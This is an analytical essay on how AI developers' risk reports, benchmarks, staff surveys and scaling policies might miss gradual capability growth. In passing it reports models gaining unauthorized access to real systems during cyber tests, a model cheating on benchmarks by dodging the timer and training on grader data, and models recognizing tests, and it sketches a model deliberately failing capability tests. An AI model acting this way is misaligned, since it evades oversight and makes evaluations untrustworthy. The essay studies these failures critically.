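The change to "low" in August had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a third party's misconfiguration let them reach the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own testing of Mythos 5.

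In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated the "low" rating and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the claims in the August report still supported a rating of "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution. So Anthropic raised the rating once because a model was more capable and once because it was less sure of its own assessment.

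The ratings are hard to compare because they are words rather than numbers. In the pilot, Anthropic explained that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. If "very low" meant anything below 1 in 1,000, a risk could double four times, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,250, without changing its rating.

A reader who looks only at the rating "low" can also miss an increase in risk. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In June, it again rated the risk as low, but higher than for any previous model.

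People have also used the risk labels loosely. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4 "very low", and METR (2025) agreed with the company but called the risk "low". The summary of the June system card mistakenly rated alignment risk "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25, then deliberately raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

The ratings also did not always cover the same risk. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but counted harm, even unintended, that a model caused as a side effect of a misaligned action.

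The list of ways a catastrophe might come about also changed. The pilot had nine, including a model leaking confidential information to damage its developer, which Anthropic considered the one it was least able to rule out. The February list had eight and no longer included leaks. Dropping them may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had also thought a leak was the furthest removed from a catastrophe, but it means that the two identical ratings did not cover quite the same risks.

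### From tens of minutes to days

The first claim in the pilot was that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than "tens of minutes of autonomous action". If it tried to carry out a complicated plan, it would probably make obvious mistakes. It sometimes got two- and three-digit arithmetic wrong, called functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic argued that relatively simple tests and safeguards were enough because Opus 4 was this limited.

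By February, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, it described Mythos Preview the same way, but for tasks that would take hours or days.

These descriptions use different units. The pilot counted how long the model worked by itself, while the later reports counted how long a specialist would need without AI. A model might finish in twenty minutes a task that takes a person two days. The standard of success also differs, since a model can be "highly capable" at tasks on which it is still unreliable. Capability has clearly grown, but dividing days by minutes would not show by how much.

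As the models improved, Anthropic changed how it used the claim that they had limited reliability. In February, this was no longer a main claim, but it still supported two of the main claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the tests and that it could not carry out ambitious long-term plans. The two main parts of the April argument covered whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop it.

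Even in April, Anthropic relied on some limits to Mythos Preview's abilities, but for much harder tasks. For example, it thought that keeping an escaped copy running undetected would be near or beyond the limit of what the model could do. It also doubted that the model could act coherently and covertly over several months.

Reliability also affects how much people let a model do. In the pilot report, Anthropic noted that it used Opus 4 much less widely, and gave it much less access, because the model was unreliable. By April, staff were using Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, and it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considered. Anthropic acknowledged that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the pathways to harm.

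So the same improvement weakened two protections, because the model became better at complex work and people gave it more chances to do it. A reviewer who updated only the claim about ability would underestimate the change.

Anthropic strengthened other parts of the argument, reporting that its monitoring and alignment tests had both improved since the release of Opus 4.6. A reviewer would have to judge whether these improvements made up for the weaker claim about reliability.

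### What the 2025 reviewers might have accepted

METR's main disagreement with the pilot was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

Both reasons were weaker by April 2026. Mythos Preview could do much longer tasks, and Anthropic was giving less weight to experience with earlier models. On their own, METR's 2025 reasons would have justified much less confidence in Mythos Preview.

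METR might still have accepted the April argument, which included new evidence. It had already accepted one revision of the series. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without major incidents. Nobody had this evidence before the release, let alone in October 2025.

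METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5 before its release in June, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This supports Anthropic's judgment about automated research, but it is little evidence of whether METR would have accepted the argument about misalignment.

The pilot contains better evidence of what its authors would have accepted. They expected models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of their tests and safeguards, and that many of the methods might then need substantial redesign. They also set conditions under which the report would no longer apply. They would almost certainly have refused to apply the 2025 argument to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not try to.

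No one could have shown them the 2026 argument in 2025, so we don't know whether they would have accepted it then. If they answered now, they would be answering with hindsight.

### The continuity argument in practice

Each report relied on experience with a recent model. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 with both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The reference point for the continuity argument therefore changed from report to report, even though Anthropic used fixed references elsewhere.

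In February, Anthropic warned that it could not use the argument to declare all its future models safe. The argument depended on the company having experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable, and on people having watched that model closely without finding serious warning signs.

These conditions limit the size of each step, and Anthropic applied them in April. It wrote that the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so it gave the continuity argument less weight. It also had less confidence in experiments on smaller models, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than those models. In the experiments, researchers had deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

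The conditions do not limit the number of steps. However, a long chain of Claude models is less worrying than a long chain of medical devices, because people gain experience with each new model. Anthropic's staff and the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when Anthropic used it as a reference.

However, every step assumes that someone would have noticed if an earlier model had been dangerous. Suppose five successive models share a dangerous trait, and ordinary use of each has a 90 percent chance of revealing it. If these chances are independent, the chance of missing the trait in all five is only 1 in 100,000. But if the 10 percent chance of missing it comes from a possible flaw in the company's monitoring, the same flaw may hide the trait every time, and the chance of missing it would stay at 1 in 10 however many models people had used.

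The 2026 incidents are evidence about this assumption. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic to complain that the earliest incident then known had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that it had missed in its July search of roughly 141,000. The set contained an even earlier incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore published its February, April and June assessments without knowing about at least one relevant incident that had already happened.

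These incidents do not show that Claude had hidden, lasting goals. They happened in cybersecurity tests, whereas the continuity argument is about what people see after a model is released more widely. In one case, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 recognized that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

Still, the incidents make a lack of known warning signs less reassuring. thezvi makes this objection to the August report. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, and he replied that the company had not noticed real intrusions until events at OpenAI led it to look. METR's remark about weeks without major incidents has a similar weakness. The remark covered public use, so the January incident does not contradict it, but METR was relying on a record that turned out to be incomplete.

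### How much Anthropic disclosed

Several parts of the series are evidence against the idea that capability grew unnoticed. In the pilot, Anthropic declined to extend its argument to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although both were already public when it finished the report. In April, it pointed out an unusually large jump in capability. In the Mythos Preview system card, it cited this jump as a reason not to offer the model to the general public.

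In the June system card, Anthropic is similarly careful about when it applies an earlier model's result to a new model. Mythos Preview had not crossed a research threshold, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could reason that they had not crossed it either. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic assessed it against the threshold directly.

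In August, Anthropic disclosed its strongest model, Model 2, even though only its staff could use it. At first, thezvi doubted the value of Risk Reports, but he changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it could have kept to itself.

A later report can also correct an earlier one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's bioweapon filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had listed these filters among its main safeguards in its February report. In August, after finding the gap, it took a less favorable view of the chemical and biological risk. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but for several months the published rating rested partly on a safeguard that was not fully in place.

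Disclosure does not guarantee that anyone examines the cumulative change. The June system card reports results for ten models, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5, on a test in which each one tries to make a small language model train faster. Those results show how far performance on that task had moved in a year. Anthropic noted the rapid improvement but considered "the most important observation" to be that Mythos 5 was only moderately better than Mythos Preview.

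The comparison chosen for Model 2 also makes the step look small. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported that the jump to this model was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. He estimates that the earlier jump was worth several release cycles, so the jump to Model 2 could be smaller and still be large.

The release of Fable 5 is probably the best example in the series of a large change made in two steps. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities. In June, it released Fable 5 to the general public, with an underlying model modestly more capable than Mythos Preview. The advance over Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model, was much larger, particularly in cybersecurity.

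But Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, they block it or pass it to Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The filters do little to prevent misalignment in other kinds of work, so Anthropic also considered whether releasing the model generally might let it undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on both risks and found no significant increase.

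In this case, reviewers did look at the larger gap. Their answer depended on the safeguards, and someone could reasonably dispute it.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. On the same day, it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the first Risk Report. It did not publish an analysis of Mythos Preview's risks until April 7, six weeks later.

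A forum user, joanv, pointed out the shared date, and another user then asked whether the Risk Report should have covered the new model. Anthropic had written that the report considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. It had also called Opus 4.6 "our most capable model", which may no longer have been true on the day the report came out.

The policy required the report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic had determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic may not have reached that conclusion by February 24. One participant also doubted that the company chose the dates to keep Mythos Preview out of the report, since giving staff access one day later would have excluded the model more clearly.

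*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that the company probably missed a different deadline. The policy required an analysis when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. On April 7, Anthropic announced that selected organizations could use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, and said that many partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using it for several weeks. If giving the model to selected organizations counted as public deployment, the analysis was late.

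A commenter replied that "public deployment" more naturally means that the general public can use a model. On that reading, Anthropic never publicly deployed Mythos Preview, and the requirement did not apply. But in the system card, Anthropic cited the rule about releasing a more capable model just before saying that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. Critics took this as a sign that Anthropic itself regarded the release as public. The commenter thought the passage might have been left over from an earlier system card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release.

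Version 3.0 also had the 30-day rule for internal models, which ran from the day the company decided that a model qualified. Anthropic's analysis was about twelve days late if it decided this on February 24, but on time if it decided after about March 8. The policy set no deadline for that decision.

The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which thought there was a strong case that the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had rated its risk as higher than that of previous models. The author was less sure, because a risk can increase without increasing significantly.

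The discussion under the post includes no reply identified as coming from Anthropic. The company revised its April analysis three days after publishing it, but the changes listed in its changelog concern other matters.

The evidence for a gap in the rules is stronger than the evidence for a clear breach. Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment before giving staff access, and a participant in joanv's thread understood that the review took 24 hours. But for six weeks, staff could use the model with the largest jump in the series, while the company's latest published analysis covered a weaker one. Version 3.4 of the policy has the same gap, so the same delay could happen again without breaking the rules.

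## Can reviewers still measure how far capability has moved?

To compare a new model with an old one, or with a fixed threshold, a reviewer needs a test that is hard enough to challenge the new model but not so hard that the old one fails completely. In 2026, Anthropic was running out of such tests.

A test is *saturated* when models score so near the top that it no longer separates a good model from a better one. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts, so a more skilled model could not have scored higher.

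Tests lose their value before any AI scores 100 percent. In the simplest version of a standard statistical model, an AI's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the AI's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. If the two are equal, the AI succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent. If its ability is already five units above the difficulty, the same gain raises its success rate only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent. On a test of 200 such problems, that is about one more correct answer, which could easily be luck.

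Anthropic had the same trouble with its tests of automated research, which it designed to rule the ability out. A model that fails basic research tasks can't be close to replacing a researcher. Passing proves much less, because the tasks are short and well defined, unlike a researcher's job, so the tests are useful only while models fail them.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic recorded that Opus 4.6 was at or near saturation on most tasks in one internal research set. On a second set, it scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 that the tasks' designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. By April, Anthropic had stopped reporting many tasks that no longer distinguished recent models from one another. The table shows four that it still reported.

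| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a piece of code run faster | 252-fold | 190-fold | 399-fold | 300-fold, or 40 hours of human work |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17-fold | 34-fold | 52-fold | 4-fold, or 4 to 8 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90%, or 40 hours |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6, or an entry-level researcher |

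From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score for speeding up training doubled, the score on the research set barely moved, and the other two scores fell. All three models are so far past the only threshold for speeding up training that there is no agreed view of what the rise from 34-fold to 52-fold means for risk.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. With an experimental set-up, Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard set-up. Anthropic also had to discard runs in which Mythos Preview cheated. In one task, it moved the work to a part of the program the timer didn't cover. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. A reviewer who missed the cheating would have overestimated the improvement.

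### A survey of 16 staff

Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it based its February judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

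The lowest option people could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero, and 40 percent is not a very low chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write in any figure.

Five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up was more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think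 Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The wording may also have influenced people, since one table described the capabilities it covered as ones "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had also learned from its own trials with software developers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would not have ruled out a dramatic speedup in research, because AI might cause one without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster even though no model had taken over a whole job.

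METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report's evidence did not establish this. It based its own judgment on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Mythos Preview made the largest capability jump in the series, but the share of worrying answers was no higher than for Opus 4.6, where five of 16 staff initially gave one. The samples are tiny and the questions may have differed, so this is weak evidence about the models. But it suggests that a reviewer could not have detected even a large change from these surveys.

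Staff estimates of productivity did rise, from a median of double for Opus 4.6 to an average of about fourfold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautioned that research also needs computing power to test ideas, and estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below the research threshold mainly because staff used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching their work. The judgment may well have been right, but outsiders could not check it.

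In August, the company was less confident than in its earlier reports. Axios reported that the company wrote about Model 2 that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Even with private data, METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

### One step, several sizes

Anthropic also combines many tests into a single index, adapted from one published by the research group Epoch AI. The index applies the statistical model described above in reverse, using the scores of about 300 AI models on hundreds of benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. No model needs a score on every benchmark, so harder benchmarks can replace saturated ones while keeping the index comparable over time.

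The index still needs benchmarks that are hard for the newest model. Anthropic had few of these for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was very uncertain. To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic fitted one straight line to earlier models and another to later ones, and compared the slopes. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models Anthropic chose as the turning point. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

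Two measures of the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 gave very different results. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the index, which thezvi reckons is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

The size of the second gain also depends on which earlier model it is measured against. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent on the research test, higher than the newer Mythos 5, so Model 2 gained 12.5 points over Mythos 5 but only 8 over Mythos Preview. The rolling comparison, with the most recent model, gives the larger gain here, although such comparisons usually make an advance look small. In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be on the expected trend and well below the company's human engineers at AI research. A model can evidently stay on trend overall while doing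 worse than its predecessor on the work that matters most for one kind of risk.

The two measures need not conflict, because the index covers a broad range of skills and the research test covers one kind of work. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal purposes and deliberately left out many general skills, which would lower its index score without making it worse at research. Anthropic's threshold is about replacing its researchers, so the research test is more relevant. But a score of 62.8 percent on that test does not mean the model could do 62.8 percent of a researcher's job, because the test may leave out the hardest parts.

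### A sharp change inside a smooth average

Suppose an index is a plain average of 100 skills. If 99 of them improve by one percentage point and the last goes from 1 percent to 90 percent, the average rises by less than two points. A reviewer who looked only at the index would see an ordinary step, even if the skill that jumped were breaking into computers.

Something similar happened with exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task into a formal test, with some of the browser's defenses removed, and reported that Mythos Preview could build working exploits "very reliably". Almost all of its successes depended on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic took those out of the test, Mythos Preview still did better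 than the earlier models.

The same step looks much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description. The score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns against conflating the two skills, since finding a weakness is different from building an attack that uses it.

An ability can appear suddenly even when the skills it depends on improve gradually. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If its success at each step rises to 90 percent, it completes the task about 35 percent of the time. Exploits probably follow this pattern to some extent, because one mistake can ruin the attempt. A reviewer who tested only the separate steps would see steady improvement and might be unprepared for the jump in completed tasks.

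Mythos Preview was clearly above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, but nobody could have learned from the index that exploits in particular had gone from rare to reliable. Not every cybersecurity skill jumped. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* notes that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the previous trend predicted on a Microsoft benchmark with plenty of room for higher scores. That is a good reason to doubt claims of a general leap in cyber ability, and also a reason to report dangerous skills separately.

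When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Within about a month, researchers had produced two harder ones, and Anthropic worked with them to test the model. A lack of hard enough benchmarks can therefore be temporary. But the new tests arrived after the decision about who could use the model, so the people who made that decision knew the model had exceeded the old benchmarks but not by how much.

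### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

Ideally, reviewers would have a measure that stays the same for years and has no easily reached maximum. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, comes close. It is measured before the later training that turns the model into a product. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. If the model typically gives the right word a probability of 25 percent, the loss is about 1.39, and at 50 percent it is about 0.69.

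In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of computation and data, would suggest a slowdown.

At seven times the old pace, seven months brings as much progress as just over four years did before. Reviewers can miss a total like this when they compare each release with the one before it. The total is strong evidence that something about OpenAI's models has changed a great deal. It also shows that a company can keep a long, consistent record of at least one measure, which makes the lack of such records elsewhere harder to excuse.

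However, a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Better prediction generally goes with better performance, but the same fall might bring a dangerous new skill or only a better grasp of how OpenAI's programmers name their files. The figures also leave out the effects of tools and of reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at long tasks. A reviewer could reasonably treat a sudden fall in loss as a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but not as a substitute for the tests.

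### Models that recognize a test

All of these measurements except pretraining loss depend on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. That is less certain if the model can tell it is being tested. In the February report, Anthropic estimated that Opus 4.6 recognized test scenarios at a "low but nontrivial rate".

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can misstate how often it recognizes a test. A variant of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests mentioned being tested less often than the ordinary version. Anthropic thought the variant recognized tests about as often, because the ordinary version tended to mention them when it was refusing something. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings for signs that it recognized tests without saying so.

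In August, Anthropic said one limitation of its misalignment assessment was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed, but argued that this only partly undermines its alignment tests. thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. This is a serious problem because a misaligned model would have the most to gain from behaving well in a test, and is also the model that testers most need to catch.

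These doubts are mainly about how models behave, but models that recognize tests could also distort measurements of their ability. Suppose one model can solve 60 percent of a set of dangerous problems and its successor can solve 80 percent. If the successor recognizes a quarter of the problems as tests and deliberately fails them, it also scores 60 percent. A reviewer comparing the two scores would conclude that capability had not changed.

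## Do the approval rules themselves change by small revisions?

A reviewer with perfect measurements could still approve a large change if the standard moved with the models. Suppose a company will not release a model that scores above 60 on a test of some dangerous skill. Its newest model scores 58, and the company decides that 60 was too cautious and raises the limit to 66. When a later model scores 64, the company raises the limit again. Every model passes the rule in force on the day of its release, but the limit now rises with the models' scores instead of staying fixed.

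Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their rules since 2023 and published lists of the main changes, so outsiders can check whether the rules have become stricter or looser.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, is a set of protections for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

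The table sorts the main changes since version 1.0, most of them listed in the change log Anthropic attaches to the policy. Anthropic does not label them this way, and a few could reasonably go in another column.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Clarifying or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for automated AI research; formal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between assessments instead of three; no sixfold safety buffer; a checkpoint instead of a threshold for autonomy | A case that a model is far from a threshold, in place of tests chosen in advance |
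| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | No protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; public safety goals; a new category for sabotage by AI | No unilateral commitment to pause; strongest security only a recommendation; no entry-level research threshold | Company plans separate from advice to the industry |
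| 3.1, early April 2026 | | | Research threshold about the pace of progress, not productivity; freedom to pause at any time |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | System cards count as earlier analyses | New threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public notice of every redaction | Full Risk Reports for at least 200 staff, not all regular-clearance staff | Research threshold not met by steady progress |

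Most of the changes that tightened the rules concern what Anthropic has to write down and who gets to see it, while those that loosened the rules more often concern what it has to do before going ahead. The main exceptions are the thresholds Anthropic added in 2024 and 2025, and it removed part of one of those in 2026.

A short entry in the log can also obscure an important change. Anthropic's entry for version 3.3 mentions only that it "refines our approach" to analyzing individual models between Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model only with those in the latest Risk Report, which stayed the same for months. Version 3.3 also allows comparison with models in system cards, so the baseline can now change with each release.

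### Four small revisions

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short of the policy in its first year. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days late. It responded by doubling the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would help avoid rushed testing. The delay was minor, and excusing it would not have required three extra months.

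Another shortfall concerned the safety buffer that Anthropic had planned to keep between a model that passed its tests and the threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a developer tests again after a fourfold increase, a model that started with this buffer would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. But if the true buffer is only threefold, the model crosses the threshold before the next test.

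Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's results. This was a fair reason to drop the figure, since a number that nobody can calculate offers little protection. But Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In 2026, working exploits went from rare to reliable from one model to the next, and the policy still had no numerical buffer.

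Anthropic changed its autonomy threshold twice. In 2023, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections and would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the first Risk Report in February 2026 Anthropic had stopped checking for autonomy and assumed that its models had it.

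In two steps, an ability that would once have triggered an alarm had become a starting assumption. The change was less serious than it sounds, because by then Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to essentially all its new models for a different reason, the risk of biological and chemical weapons.

The fourth revision, in May 2025, concerned theft by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards) than through theft. Eight days after the revision, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

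The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic made it shortly before it would have to meet the standard, and could have made it a year earlier.

### The research threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, and in March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in scaling.

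On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that the lower threshold had been reached. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

That would be a 100 percent speedup. thezvi reports two AI-generated estimates of the speedup that Opus 4.6 would have provided, about 9 percent and about 30 percent. He thought the real figure was higher but still wanted another threshold below 100 percent. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier thresholds might be sensible, but it has not added any.

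This is the clearest case of a threshold disappearing just as models approached it, though the practical loss was smaller than it looks. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports that did not depend on the threshold, and it now writes Risk Reports too. Readers can still get much of the analysis, but a model becoming able to replace a junior researcher no longer triggers it.

In its April 2 revision, Anthropic explained that a doubled rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities overall. Some readers had thought it might mean researchers' productivity, though Anthropic's reading fits the original words more naturally. The choice mattered because Anthropic's staff soon estimated that Mythos Preview had increased productivity fourfold. By that estimate, the model would have met a threshold for productivity, but not one for the overall pace of progress.

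The July revision narrowed the threshold again by excluding steady progress. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each revision, and each ruled out an interpretation that models would have satisfied sooner. A change to the policy's threshold for novel weapons went partly the other way. In version 3.0, that threshold concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic has since lowered this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, although it also rewrote the test of what the model must be able to do.

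### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 was a large change that Anthropic announced and explained at length. Under the old policy, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. People reasonably took this to mean that it would pause if it had to. In the new policy, Anthropic listed what the whole industry ought to do and promised to do only part of it regardless of what its competitors did.

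Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Another reason was that a strict rule can make people less honest about whether it applies. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a threshold could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so it had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one.

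thezvi passes on a reply to this argument from another critic, aysja. If a company can't trust itself to measure capabilities when a pause depends on the result, then its experiment in governing itself has failed. thezvi adds that at least the company noticed. The two sides agree about the incentive, but they disagree about whether the company should change the rule or give the measuring to someone else.

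Even this rewrite followed smaller steps. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic added a footnote that widened the exception, allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The change log for version 2.0, which covers only the most notable changes, omits this one. Many people continued to believe that the commitment to pause was firm, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

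Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor, or to escape the promise by arguing that its models added little risk. They also valued the new information about internal models. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly grade its own work and that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then.

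thezvi was much harsher. He objected that Anthropic now promises to make a strong argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is strong. "Oh, the goalposts you'll move", he wrote. A company can always convince itself if enough is at stake, and the old safety levels had at least forced it either to do what it had said or to admit that it had not. He did welcome the new attention to sabotage and the approval that the board and the trust must give in some cases.

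Both accounts are compatible with what happened in November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Giving up the commitment did not stop it from pausing, but it chose when to pause, and outsiders have less of a standard for saying it should have paused sooner.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI (2023) called its first *Preparedness Framework* a "living document" and a beta version. The critics did not object to revision itself, and thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad that the company might still change the framework, partly because he thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

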